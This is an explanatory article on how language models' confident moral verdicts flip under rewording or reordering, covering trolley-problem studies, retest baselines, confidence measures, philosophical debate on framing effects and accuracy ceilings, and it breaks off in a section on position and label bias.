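# Confident Moral Verdicts from Language Models That Flip Under Rephrasing or Reordering

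## What it means for a confident moral verdict to flip

People ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, moral questions such as who was at fault in a family quarrel, whether to report a colleague, or whether saving five lives can justify taking one. The answer a model commits to is its verdict, which it often states in firm language. A verdict flips when the model switches to an incompatible one even though nothing morally relevant in the question has changed. For example, a model might change its answer from "yes" to "no" after someone swaps the order of two options or rewords a sentence. Researchers study how often flips happen, what causes them, and whether a model shows less confidence on the questions where its verdict is unstable.

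### ChatGPT and the trolley

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) provides an early example. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked it the same question in different wordings, such as "Would it be right to sacrifice one person to save five others?" They opened a new conversation each time so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. The answers were all well phrased, but some supported the sacrifice and others opposed it. The researchers kept three answers on each side.

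A week later, the researchers showed these answers to 1,851 US residents recruited online. Each participant judged one version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" version, pulling a switch diverts it onto a track where it kills one person. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people accept pulling the switch but reject pushing the stranger. Before judging, each participant read one of the six answers, which the researchers attributed either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor". The study had 24 conditions, combining two versions of the dilemma, two directions of advice, two labels and three texts per direction.

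The advice considerably changed people's judgments, most of all in the bridge version. In that version, 63% of people who read ChatGPT's advice to push thought pushing was right, compared with 25% of those who read the opposite advice. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), a follow-up by the same team, reports figures of 72% and 17% when the advice was attributed to a "moral advisor". So the advice reversed the majority view, and knowing that it came from a chatbot did little to reduce its influence.

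Participants also didn't notice the advice's influence. 80% said they would have judged the same way without it. But the judgments they thought they would have made on their own still leaned toward the advice they had read. If they had been able to set the advice aside, those judgments should have been similar whichever advice they had read. Participants were slightly more likely to suspect that the advice had influenced others, with only 67% thinking the other participants would have judged the same way without it.

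No group judged without advice, so the experiment measures the gap between judgments made after opposite advice, not how far each piece of advice moved people from their starting point. The analysis also covers only the 767 participants (41%) who could afterwards identify both the adviser and the advice. The result therefore describes people who read carefully, which may not be how most people read a chatbot's answers.

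The follow-up experiment, with 1,269 participants and only the bridge version, found much the same gap, 70% versus 27%, when the advice was attributed to ChatGPT. Removing the supporting argument from the advice made no detectable difference (77% versus 23%). By then, ChatGPT reliably recognized the trolley problem and no longer took a side. The 2023 paper had anticipated this fix but warned that everyday dilemmas are harder to recognize.

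### Why one question can get two answers

In the preprint *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) write that ChatGPT would "randomly argue for or against the sacrifice" as they rephrased the question and kept asking. To measure flips, it is important to know whether the new wording changed the answer or the old wording would have produced the same mixture, and the six retained answers are not enough to tell.

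The doubt arises from the way language models generate text. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token that could come next and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure until the answer is complete. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, shifts a model's probabilities toward answers that people find desirable. Two draws from the shifted probabilities can still differ.

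A setting called temperature controls how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary. If token *i* has score *z*, its probability is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 60% and "No" 40% at *T* = 1. With the same scores, "Yes" rises to 69% at *T* = 0.5 and about 98% at *T* = 0.1. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) reports that temperature alone could move the rate of violations by as much as 48 percentage points in tests of models acting as agents.

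Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, show how much answers can vary when the wording stays fixed. For each dilemma, they sent the same prompt 1,000 times to OpenAI's GPT-4o and 1,000 times to its o1-mini, which generates intermediate reasoning before it answers. The prompt asked whether to pull the lever or whether to push the person, depending on the dilemma, and required a yes or a no.

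| Dilemma | Model | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley (lever) | GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Trolley (lever) | o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Footbridge (push) | GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Footbridge (push) | o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

In the first row, the chance that two runs of the same prompt give opposite verdicts is 2 × 0.415 × 0.307, or about one in four. An experimenter who asked GPT-4o the lever question once, then asked a reworded version once and counted contradictions, would therefore find "flips" in about a quarter of trials even if the rewording had no effect. The same experiment with o1-mini would find none on the lever question and about 16% on the footbridge question, so consistency on one dilemma doesn't guarantee consistency on a similar one.

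Measuring flips therefore requires a retest baseline, which is how often the verdict changes when the identical prompt is run again. Only changes above that rate count as an effect of wording. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, estimate the baseline from three runs of each prompt. Libert and colleagues run every wording 100 times and subtract the variance expected from chance, which is *p*(1 − *p*)/100 for a verdict that appears at rate *p*. When *p* is one half, the standard deviation is 5 percentage points for each wording, so two wordings can easily differ by several points by chance.

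### Changes that should not matter

A meaning-preserving change alters the wording, order, labels or layout of a case but leaves every morally relevant fact the same, such as calling the options "1" and "2" instead of "A" and "B". The philosopher Joshua May illustrates the difference with an example reported by his university's news service (UAB Reporter, 2026). Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when it protects a surprise party, whereas deceit is no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday. The party is morally relevant and the day is not, so a verdict that changes only because the day did has flipped.

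It is not always clear whether a changed verdict counts as a flip. Rewriting a story from the first person to the third may keep the facts the same but remove a hint about who is telling it and why. The answer then depends on whether the hint was morally relevant, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

Many experiments use forced-choice questions, which allow only fixed answers, with instructions such as "Answer only with Yes or No". This makes flips easy to count but can hide qualified answers. In more than a quarter of its answers to the lever question, GPT-4o did not follow the format and discussed the difficulty instead, which Pfeffer and colleagues concede may be a reasonable response to an ambiguous case. A change from "yes" to "it depends" is not a flip, because the two answers are compatible.

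A protocol is the way a model is asked for its judgment. One protocol asks for the verdict first and then the explanation, another asks for the explanation first, and a third puts the task instructions in the system message, the text a developer writes to set up the model before the user writes anything. The dilemma can be worded identically in all three. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat changes of protocol separately from changes to the story, which is useful because a model that keeps its verdict under one kind of change may change it under the other.

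### Three readings of confidence

"Confident" is harder to define than "verdict". Researchers can use it to mean at least three different quantities, and the same answer can be high on one and low on another.

Answer probability is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer, such as 0.93 for "Yes" and 0.07 for "No". Reading it requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies do not always provide. If a model reasons at length before answering, the answer probability describes only the last step, when the reasoning may already have decided the answer.

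Measuring how much the verdicts vary over repeated runs of one prompt needs no such access. The usual score is normalized entropy, −Σ *p* log *p* / log *k*, where *k* is the number of possible verdicts and each *p* is the share of runs that gave one of them. It is 0 when every run agrees and 1 when the verdicts divide evenly. Nine "yes" and one "no" give 0.47. GPT-4o's clear answers to the lever question, 415 against 307, give 0.98.

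Stated confidence is the level of certainty expressed in the output, either as a number ("I am 90% sure") or in words such as "clearly" and "perhaps". It is the only one of the three that an ordinary user sees. The 2022 transcripts also showed only stated confidence, and each answer sounded assured even though a new conversation could produce the opposite answer.

A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.55 can still write "clearly, yes". At temperature zero, it will repeat "yes" on practically every run, so the spread falls to 0 while the answer probability stays barely above one half. A worse case is a model that answers "yes" on 100 of 100 runs under one wording and "no" on 100 of 100 under another. The spread is 0 both times, so rerunning each prompt would make the model look perfectly decided, and only a comparison across the wordings reveals the change. This is a confident flip,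 because the model gave both incompatible verdicts with high confidence.

### Performance and competence

A flip matters even when both answers are defensible, in large part because of a distinction that Haas and colleagues drew in *Nature* in 2026 between moral performance and moral competence. Moral performance is producing morally appropriate output, and moral competence is producing it on the basis of the considerations that make it appropriate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from the use of it on a given occasion. When people perform well, we explain it by their competence. That inference is shaky for language models because they have trained on enormous quantities of human moral argument, very likely including the standard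 test questions and commentary on them. A model's good answer may reflect reasoning about the case, or it may imitate the way such reasoning usually reads, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem.

Their remedy, according to UAB Reporter, is to write questions no model has seen before and present each scenario in many wordings and formats, varying some details that matter morally and some that do not. A competent judge should respond only to the morally relevant changes. On this view, a verdict that flips when only irrelevant details change is evidence against competence, because something other than the relevant considerations decided it.

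Chomsky's distinction is also a reason to be cautious about that evidence. A fluent speaker who stumbles over a sentence still knows the grammar, and one flip might be a similar slip. A pattern of flips is harder to explain this way. Stable verdicts prove little, because a model could repeat the same borrowed opinion under every wording. Some researchers also think the general pessimism has gone too far. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) found that when frontier models wrote their own marking schemes for moral cases, these captured 83 to 89% of the considerations in human-written schemes. This is some evidence that the models grasp what matters in a case, but it doesn't show whether their verdicts follow from it.

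Competence may also include knowing what one does not know. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, divide moral competence into five abilities:

- identifying the morally relevant features of a situation
- weighting them by importance
- giving the reasons why each one matters
- combining those reasons into an overall judgment
- recognizing what further information the judgment needs

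Most tests give a model a tidy case and score its verdict, so a model that always answers does well even when the facts are thin. Kilov and colleagues had about 590 people compare answers from six models with answers from laypeople. On 12 cases from published collections, four of the models were better than the laypeople at naming further information that would help. The researchers then wrote 12 new cases that hid the relevant details among irrelevant ones. On these, only Gemini 1.5 Flash kept that advantage, and three models now did worse than the laypeople at identifying the relevant features.

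However, the prompt explicitly asked every model what further information would be useful, so the results cannot show whether a model would mention missing information unasked. Missing information is also only one source of doubt. A model might list every open question about a case without indicating that its verdict would reverse if the options were swapped.

### Two steps

For any model and any set of moral cases, we still need to establish whether meaning-preserving changes flip the verdict more often than the retest baseline would predict. We also need to establish whether the model's confidence, under whichever of the three readings is used, was lower on the cases where the verdict flipped.

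The second step tests self-knowledge, on the idea that a competent judge who knows a verdict is fragile will be less confident in it. It is also practical because it measures discrimination, the degree to which confidence is lower on the cases that flip than on the cases that hold, which requires only a record of which cases flipped. Measuring calibration, the match between confidence and the rate of being right, would require an answer key, and most dilemmas have no agreed key.

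Suppose three models each flip on the same 20 of 100 cases. The first reports 95% confidence on all 100. The second reports 95% on the 80 that hold and 60% on the 20 that flip. The third reports 60% on all 100. Their flip rates are identical, but only the second model's confidence scores help a user identify the verdicts that flip. The third model sounds more modest than the first, but its scores are no more useful for finding those 20 cases.

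## Why an unstable verdict should be held with less confidence

It may seem obvious that a competent judge should be less sure of a fragile verdict, but we still need to ask how much doubt the judge should have, and whether the judge should have any when the verdict happens to be right. Philosophers debated these questions before chatbots existed, when arguing about whether people can trust their own moral intuitions. An intuition in this debate is a moral belief that someone holds without inferring it from other beliefs, such as the immediate sense that pushing a stranger off a bridge is wrong. Moral intuitionists think that some of these beliefs need no further support.

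### The argument from framing effects

Psychologists have found that the wording and order of cases can change people's judgments about them. Philosophers in this debate call these changes framing effects. In the most famous example, in 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When told that one program would save 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% chose the same program when told that 400 people would die under it.

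The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong turned such findings against intuitionism in his essay *Framing Moral Intuitions* (2008). Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, reproduces his argument in five steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. If we form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and we ought to know this, then we need to confirm them by inference from something else before they are justified.
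2. Moral intuitions are unreliable wherever framing effects influence them.
3. Framing effects influence moral intuitions in many circumstances.
4. We ought to know that they do.
5. So in those circumstances, our moral intuitions need confirmation before they are justified.

The first step is a general rule about evidence. For example, someone who knows that a thermometer is often wrong should check it against another one before relying on it. The second step applies this rule to framing, because a person who would call an act right under one description and wrong under an equivalent one must be mistaken in one of those cases, even if nobody can tell which. The third step comes from psychology, and the fourth is that we can't excuse ourselves by ignoring the psychology.

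Sinnott-Armstrong concludes only that an intuition isn't enough by itself to justify a moral belief, not that our intuitions are false or that no moral belief is ever justified. A user who asks a chatbot a moral question once and acts on the answer is in much the same position as a person who relies on an unchecked intuition.

### How often the frame decides the verdict

The weak point in the argument is the claim that framing makes intuitions unreliable wherever it influences them, because framing could reverse nearly every verdict or only one in a thousand. We sometimes see things wrongly too, and few philosophers conclude that we must stop trusting our eyes.

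Demaree-Cotton argues that reliability depends on how likely the frame is to determine the verdict. A frame determines a verdict when the person would have reached an incompatible one if only the frame had changed. In her amended version of Sinnott-Armstrong's argument, intuitions are unreliable if frames are *sufficiently likely* to determine them, and he has to show that this is so in many circumstances. That requires numbers, which he had not extracted from the experiments. His own example of a belief too unreliable to be justified had a 45% chance of error.

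She gets her numbers by comparing groups of people who saw different frames. If 90% of one group call an act right and only 20% of the other do, she infers a 70% chance that the frame determined a given person's verdict. In a 1996 study, Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron told people about a man who lies to a buyer about a defect in his car. Participants rated the lie when the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. Among those who read about the stranger first, 88% rated lying to the friend as worse than lying to the stranger, compared with 66% of those who read about the friend first. By her method, that 22-point difference means 78% of people would have made the same judgment in either order.

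She repeats the calculation for 30 statistically significant effects. The share of unchanged judgments ranges from 60% to 96% and averages about 80%. The average excludes comparisons that found no significant effect, which would have raised it. She also expects framing to affect judgments less in ordinary life, because the experiments use strange dilemmas on which few people have firm views. She thinks an 80% chance of the same verdict is enough for an initial justification that later evidence could overturn, though she admits she has only a weak sense of where to draw the line.

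The 80% figure is less reliable than it looks, because comparing two groups shows only the net shift. Suppose a change of wording would move 30 people in 100 from "right" to "wrong" and 20 from "wrong" to "right". The share who say "right" falls by only 10 points, yet 50 people have flipped. The net shift equals the share who flip only if nobody moves against the trend, which Demaree-Cotton assumes.

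In the car story, 12% of one group and 34% of the other did not rate the lie to the friend as worse. If all of these people would have answered the other way in the other order, the flip rate would be 46%. The results therefore fit any flip rate from 22% to 46%. Small differences between groups are even less informative. In one study that she includes, 46% of people found it acceptable to push the man off the footbridge when they saw the cases in one order, and 48% did in the other order. Her table records no framing effect there, but the two percentages alone are compatible with any flip rate from 2% to 94%. Nobody believes the rate was close to 94%, but the design couldn't have detected it if it had been.

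Sinnott-Armstrong and his co-authors have made this criticism. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) object in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* that a difference between groups does not measure the chance that a frame determines a randomly chosen person's judgment. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) tested four types of framing by giving the same people both versions, and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

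Publication bias could also cause an error in the opposite direction. McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants that described the same outcome positively or negatively, for example as lives saved or lives lost. In experiments that compared separate groups, the average effect was half a standard deviation. But small studies with weak results were missing from the literature, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.22 standard deviations. Most of the effects in Demaree-Cotton's table come from changes of order, so the correction doesn't transfer directly. Still, if the same bias affects those studies, the group differences in her table are too large. We can't say whether this outweighs the flips that her method misses.

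Researchers who study language models can avoid the first problem by giving the same model both versions in separate conversations and counting the flips.

Another uncertainty is how frames combine. Each case comes with a particular wording, order and source. If these three features each had an independent 20% chance of determining the verdict, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Demaree-Cotton raises this worry herself and replies that nobody had studied how several frames interact.

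Even with a perfect estimate of the instability, the two sides might disagree about how much is too much. Joshua May thinks that framing changes only a minority of moral judgments, and changes them slightly. *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (McDonald, Yin and colleagues, 2019) argues that framing would cause trouble even if he were right. In their later paper, McDonald and colleagues add that the acceptable error rate depends on the stakes, since moral mistakes can break up friendships and families. This dispute arises because the philosophers are asking whether an intuition is justified, which is a yes-or-no question. Confidence comes in degrees, so it can fall in proportion to the instability without anyone having to agree on a threshold.

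### A ceiling on accuracy without an answer key

Consistency alone can't settle how far confidence should fall, because a person can give the same wrong answer every time. Andow (2016) makes this point in *Reliable but not home free?*, since Demaree-Cotton sometimes reads 80% consistency as 80% reliability. The 80% figure measures how much framing contributes to instability, not how often people are right.

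Flips set an upper limit on how often a model's verdicts can be right, because two incompatible verdicts on the same case can't, by definition, both be correct (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022, *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*). Strictly speaking, "pulling the lever is wrong" about one description doesn't contradict "pulling the lever is not wrong" about another. But Demaree-Cotton notes that a moral judgment commits us to the same judgment about every case that is alike in all morally relevant respects, so someone who calls an act wrong can't consistently call it fine when a narrator with a Scottish accent tells the same story.

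Now put a set of dilemmas to a model in two wordings each, and let *f* be the flip rate. Where the verdict holds, both answers may be right. Where it flips, at most one of the two is right. Average accuracy is therefore at most

(1 − *f*) × 1 + *f* × ½ = 1 − *f*/2.

Suppose a model judges 100 dilemmas, each posed in two ways, and its verdict flips on 24 of them. The 76 stable dilemmas can contribute at most 152 correct verdicts. The other 24 can contribute at most 24, because two opposite verdicts can't both be right. So at most 176 of the 200 verdicts, or 88%, are correct. If the model's confidence averages 95%, and we read confidence as the probability of being right, that average is at least 7 points too high. We can show this without knowing the right answer to any dilemma.

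The same reasoning applies to a single case. If a model is 95% confident that an act is wrong under one wording and 95% confident that it is not wrong under another, the two probabilities add up to 190%. Probabilities of incompatible claims can't add up to more than 100%, so confidence in the two verdicts should average no more than 50%.

With more than two wordings, the ceiling on accuracy for each dilemma is the share of wordings that produce its most common verdict. If ten wordings produce seven "yes" and three "no", at most seven verdicts are right, whichever answer is correct. The ceiling for the whole set is the average of these shares. Suppose that, of 100 dilemmas, 70 get the same verdict under all ten wordings, 20 split eight to two, and 10 split evenly. The ceiling is then 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.5, or 91%.

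This is a ceiling, and the true accuracy may be far lower. A model that never flips has a ceiling of 100%, even if all its verdicts are wrong. Strict yes-or-no questions also have a floor, because one of two contradictory answers must be right. With 24 flips in 100, accuracy lies between 12% and 88%. For Demaree-Cotton's figure of 80% unchanged judgments, the range is 10% to 90%. So flips alone can never show that a judge is wrong more than half the time on yes-or-no questions, as Andow also notes. Where more verdicts are possible, the ceiling can be lower, because if three wordings produce three incompatible verdicts, at most one can be correct.

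This arithmetic applies whatever causes a flip. Researchers measuring the effect of wording must first subtract the rate at which answers flip when the same prompt is repeated, but those flips still count here because two incompatible answers can't both be right. In Pfeffer and colleagues' repeated runs of the lever question, for example, at most 57% of GPT-4o's clear answers could have been right.

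The ceiling also doesn't require a belief in moral facts. Demaree-Cotton remarks that people who deny that moral judgments are true or false can still call a process unacceptable if it produces both verdicts. They can replace "right" with "acceptable" throughout, as long as two incompatible verdicts are never both acceptable.

But sometimes two *choices* are both acceptable. Suppose two strangers, Ann and Ben, are drowning and a bystander has one life ring. The bystander may throw it to either of them. If a model picks Ann under one wording and Ben under another, its answers don't contradict each other.

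Whether this objection succeeds depends on the question. Either answer to "Whom would you save?" may be permissible, but "yes" and "no" can't both be correct answers to "Would it be wrong to save Ben?" Partly for this reason, Demaree-Cotton excludes studies that asked people only what they would choose, and anyone who uses the ceiling has to check which kind of question was asked. If 10 of the 24 flips were between permissible choices, only 14 would count, the ceiling would rise to 93%, and an average confidence of 95% would be only 2 points too high.

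The objection is a weaker defense of a model that is emphatic both times. If it answers "clearly Ann" and then "clearly Ben", each answer implies that the other choice would have been worse, not just that the chosen one is permissible. A judge who sees that both are permissible can say so. If the only allowed answers are "Ann" and "Ben", the natural way to express the tie is low confidence.

### When order or wording carries information

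The ceiling also assumes that nothing morally relevant changed between the two versions. Critics doubt this for many famous frames. Readers can take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", which makes the program sound better than one under which 400 people will die. A speaker who mentions one option first may be hinting that they prefer it. McDonald and colleagues reply that critics must make this case frame by frame, and that judgments are still unreliable if they change between equivalent frames.

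Demaree-Cotton uses the objection against some of the largest effects in her table. In one study, a character had to decide whether to shoot one captive to save the others. When the character was "Jim", 53% of laypeople thought he was obliged to shoot, compared with 19% when the character was "you". She argues that readers know things about their own motives and abilities that they don't know about Jim's, so the case has changed. She may be right, but the philosophers in the same study moved the other way, from 9% for "Jim" to 36% for "you". If the word "you" conveyed morally relevant information, the two groups drew opposite conclusions from it.

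Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, distinguish two ways that the order of presentation can change a verdict. Suppose a survey asks about pushing the stranger and then about pulling the lever. By the time people reach the lever case, they have already thought about killing one person to save five, so they may reasonably judge it differently from people who started with it. This is an updating effect, and it may reflect learning. A proper order effect occurs when people have seen all the same material before they judge, and the order still changes their verdict.

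Horne and Livengood argue that an updating effect is not in itself a reason to think a judgment unreliable, and that the evidence for proper order effects in philosophical judgments is weak. They add that if we distrusted every judgment with order effects, we would also have to distrust perception, memory and testimony, because order influences all of them.

Many human experiments are open to this criticism because they ask for a verdict after each case in a series. The criticism does not apply to swapping two options within one prompt, because the model processes the whole prompt before it produces the first word of its answer. Both versions therefore give it the same material, and any flip beyond the retest baseline is a real order effect. Updating could explain a change between dilemmas within one long conversation, which is a good reason to start a new conversation for each prompt.

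The objection that this reasoning would also condemn perception is weaker if instability only calls for less confidence. If swapping the order of two lines reversed 2% of our judgments about which is longer, those judgments could still be up to 99% accurate across both orders, and we could go on trusting our eyes.

Researchers can also test whether people who change their verdicts have learned something. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart, changing only the characters' names so that participants would be less likely to remember the dilemmas. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the character should sacrifice one person to save the others. On average, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint between sessions. The figure was 8% for a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs and 20% for a bystander who could divert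 poison gas. The reversals were large, averaging 3.56 points, and 54% of participants reversed themselves at least once.

If these people had changed their minds for good reasons, their new views should have lasted. But when 241 of them returned for a third session about a week later, those who had switched sides on a dilemma were more likely to switch again. Questionnaires on open-minded and reflective thinking barely predicted who would change. People who said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their minds accounted for only about 19% of the reversals. Most of the reversals don't look like learning, though the evidence isn't decisive, because self-reports are a poor guide to why people change their minds and a rating one point from the middle may express indecision more than a verdict. A model that answers the same question in two new conversations has even less opportunity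 to learn between them.

### Doubting a judgment that may be right

Even if the flips are real errors, there is a respectable argument that a judge need not become less confident because of them.

*Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen, 2010) begins with an updated weather forecast, which may oblige me to change my mind about tomorrow's sunshine but doesn't suggest that I reasoned badly before. If a doctor settles on a diagnosis and then learns that she has been awake for 36 hours, she has learned nothing new about the patient, but she has evidence that her reasoning may be faulty. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence. A model's high flip rate is evidence of the same kind. It bears on whether the model is likely to have judged a particular lie correctly, but not on whether the lie was wrong.

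Many philosophers think the doctor should become less confident. Others think that if she read the symptoms correctly, they support her diagnosis as strongly as before, despite her lack of sleep. Schoenfield (2022), in *Deferring to Doubt*, argues that anyone who wants us to abandon beliefs on higher-order grounds needs a principle that applies to the tired doctor but doesn't also lead to doubt about everything, since we can set aside even our trust in our senses or memory and ask what remains. She argues that no such principle is available, and that reasoning aimed at truth can't settle when we should defer to doubt.

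This is a serious challenge to a general theory of self-doubt, but it does little to justify the confidence of a judge who has flipped. The view that sound reasoning keeps its force protects only verdicts that rest on sound reasoning, and when two verdicts are incompatible, at least one is wrong. In the example with 24 flips, the judge gave 48 verdicts on those dilemmas, and at least 24 were wrong. If the judge held all 48 with 95% confidence, it was 95% confident in at least 24 wrong verdicts. Perhaps it was entitled to be sure of the others, but no one, including the judge, can identify them from its confidence.

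For a person who relies on a model, its flip rate is ordinary evidence about how reliable it is, like a thermometer's error record. The user has to discount the verdict whether or not the model was in some sense entitled to its confidence, and a stated confidence of 95% makes it harder to discount correctly.

Schoenfield's challenge is more troubling when we ask how far the doubt should spread. Flips on trolley problems give us very little reason to doubt that torturing a child is wrong. Demaree-Cotton cites the philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau, who is confident that no change of wording or context could shake a belief like that. Measured flip rates help keep the doubt in proportion, because they can be high for one type of case and close to zero for another. But somebody has to decide which cases belong to the same type, because the flip rate doesn't settle that.

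### Which verdicts deserve the doubt

An average flip rate doesn't show which verdicts deserve less confidence. Suppose two models each flip on 20% of dilemmas. In the first, every dilemma has the same 20% chance of flipping, so the model's confidence should be at most 90% on each one. In the second, 20 particular dilemmas out of 100 always flip and the other 80 never do, so the model could be highly confident on the 80 but should be close to 50% on the 20. Demaree-Cotton raises a parallel question about people. A 20% rate could mean that framing sways everyone occasionally or a fifth of people all the time, and she suspects that the truth lies in between.

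Andow offers a reason to expect that fragile verdicts will often be weakly held. Intuitions differ in strength as well as direction. Imagine a scale from −10, for "certainly wrong", to +10, for "certainly right", and a change of wording that moves every judgment down by 2 points. A judgment at +1 becomes −1, so the verdict flips, while a judgment at +7 becomes +5 and the verdict holds. The verdicts most likely to flip are therefore those near the middle of the scale, and a judge who accurately reports how strongly they lean will sound unsure about them.

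On this picture, a judge that confidently gives opposite verdicts on two wordings of the same question has one of two problems. Either the change in wording moved it from a strong lean one way to a strong lean the other way, or its stated confidence didn't match the strength of its lean. Fixing the first problem would mean making its verdicts steadier, while fixing the second would mean making its reports of confidence more accurate.

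Andow is mainly concerned that a frame can weaken a conviction without reversing it, which a count of flips would miss. He calculates effect sizes for a study by Alex Wiegmann and colleagues, in which people judged the same trolley cases in different orders. Average ratings differed by 1.1 to 1.4 points on a six-point scale, a large effect. For a case in which the character opens a trapdoor, the average was 3.24 in one order and 2.12 in the other. Both are on the same side of the midpoint, but the second is much further from it.

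The strength of an intuition matters because people use it to weigh one consideration against another. In Andow's example, John and Jane both think it wrong to claim state benefits without a legal entitlement, and both think the state should support people with certain disabilities. John feels strongly about the first and Jane about the second, so they will probably favor different benefit systems even though they agree on both points. Some evidence suggests that framing affects how people weigh considerations more than which ones they think are relevant. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* discusses a study in which framing did not affect people's intuitions about which features of a case matter morally.

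A model's measured confidence may also depend on the wording. If a model gives the same verdict under two wordings but reports 90% confidence under one and 60% under the other, its verdict has not flipped, but neither number alone is a good guide to how confident it is.

The argument so far shows where doubt belongs. Calling a failure to place it there a lack of moral *competence* requires a further step, which accounts of virtue as a skill supply. Julia Annas, in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), compares becoming virtuous to learning the piano. The learner must understand what the teacher is doing and try to do it better, and the result is a flexible ability, unlike the habit of a commuter who drives the usual route without thinking. Matt Stichter, in *The Skillfulness of Virtue* (2018), draws on psychological research into how skilled people regulate themselves by comparing their performance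 with a standard and adjusting it when it falls short.

If moral judgment is a skill like climbing, then part of the skill is recognizing when a case is beyond one's ability. A climber who trusts every hold equally is a worse climber for it, and a judge who is equally confident in stable and unstable verdicts would likewise lack part of what it takes to judge well.

The comparison is imperfect because climbers get clear feedback when they slip, and moral judges rarely do. Someone who hears a story told one way may have no sign that another telling would have changed their mind. But they can check by asking how a quarrel would look if the other party had described it, or if the roles were reversed, which is a familiar part of thinking fairly. A judge who does this will find some of the flips before giving a verdict.

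Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an engineer, gave an account of expertise that seems to leave no room for such checking. *Mind over Machine* (1986) describes how beginners follow rules while experts simply see what to do and do it. It reports that a chess master who had to add up numbers read out to him could still hold his own against a strong opponent at five seconds a move. The brothers later extended the account to ethics, where they said a mature person usually responds well without deliberating. If they are right, an immediate, confident verdict could be a sign of expertise, and self-monitoring could be a habit that experts outgrow.

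However, the brothers thought that experts do stop and examine their intuitions when a situation feels unfamiliar, or when the stakes are high and there is time. So on this account too, experts behave differently at the limits of their skill. The brothers disagree with Annas and Stichter mainly about whether the expert is actively watching for problems or simply gets a sense that something is wrong. Also, the chess master succeeded at a game he had played thousands of times with a clear result each time, which trains intuition much better than moral life does.

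The Dreyfus account shows that it would be too strict to require a judge to state confidence as a percentage. An expert might express doubt by asking for more facts or declining to choose. But neither account of skill is compatible with a judge who sounds equally sure whether or not the verdict depends on the wording.

Requiring that competent judges never flip would also be too strict. Demaree-Cotton's table includes results from Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who gave philosophers pairs of cases in which someone either brings about a death or allows it. Among those with a doctorate and a specialty in ethics, 38% judged the act and the omission in one pair morally equal when the act came first, compared with 17% when the omission came first. A standard that ruled out every such effect would disqualify many people who teach ethics. A more reasonable standard would ask judges to be less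 confident when their verdicts are less stable, although whether even people meet it is a separate question.

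## Reordering, relabelling and rewording a forced choice

The smallest meaning-preserving changes keep the story the same and alter only how the question presents the choice. Each shortened example below involves either a self-driving car whose brakes have failed or a roommate who needs help during an important call.

| Change | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the options | Case 1: swerve and kill the passengers. Case 2: drive on and kill the pedestrians. | Case 1: drive on and kill the pedestrians. Case 2: swerve and kill the passengers. |
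| Swap the labels | Case 1: swerve. Case 2: drive on. | Case 2: swerve. Case 1: drive on. |
| Replace the labels | Case 1: swerve. Case 2: drive on. | (A) swerve. (B) drive on. |
| Swap the answer words | Answer yes or no. | Answer no or yes. |
| Turn the question around | Should I leave the call to help? | Should I refrain from leaving the call to help? |

A model with a settled view should favor the same course of action in both versions. When the question is reversed, the model should switch its answer between "yes" and "no", because each word now stands for the opposite course.

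### Position, label and answer word

A model may have a position bias, which is a tendency to choose whichever option comes first or whichever comes last. It may also favour a particular label, such as "Case 1" or "B", regardless of what the label stands for. On yes-or-no questions, it may favour "yes" or "no". Any of these biases can decide a forced choice, because the answer doesn't depend only on the content of the dilemma.

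Suppose the original prompt lists "Case 1: swerve" and then "Case 2: drive on". Three imaginary models, each with a single tendency, would answer as follows.

| Tendency | Original | Options swapped | Labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers swerving | Swerve | Swerve | Swerve |
| Picks the first option | Swerve | Drive on | Swerve |
| Picks "Case 1" | Swerve | Drive on | Drive on |

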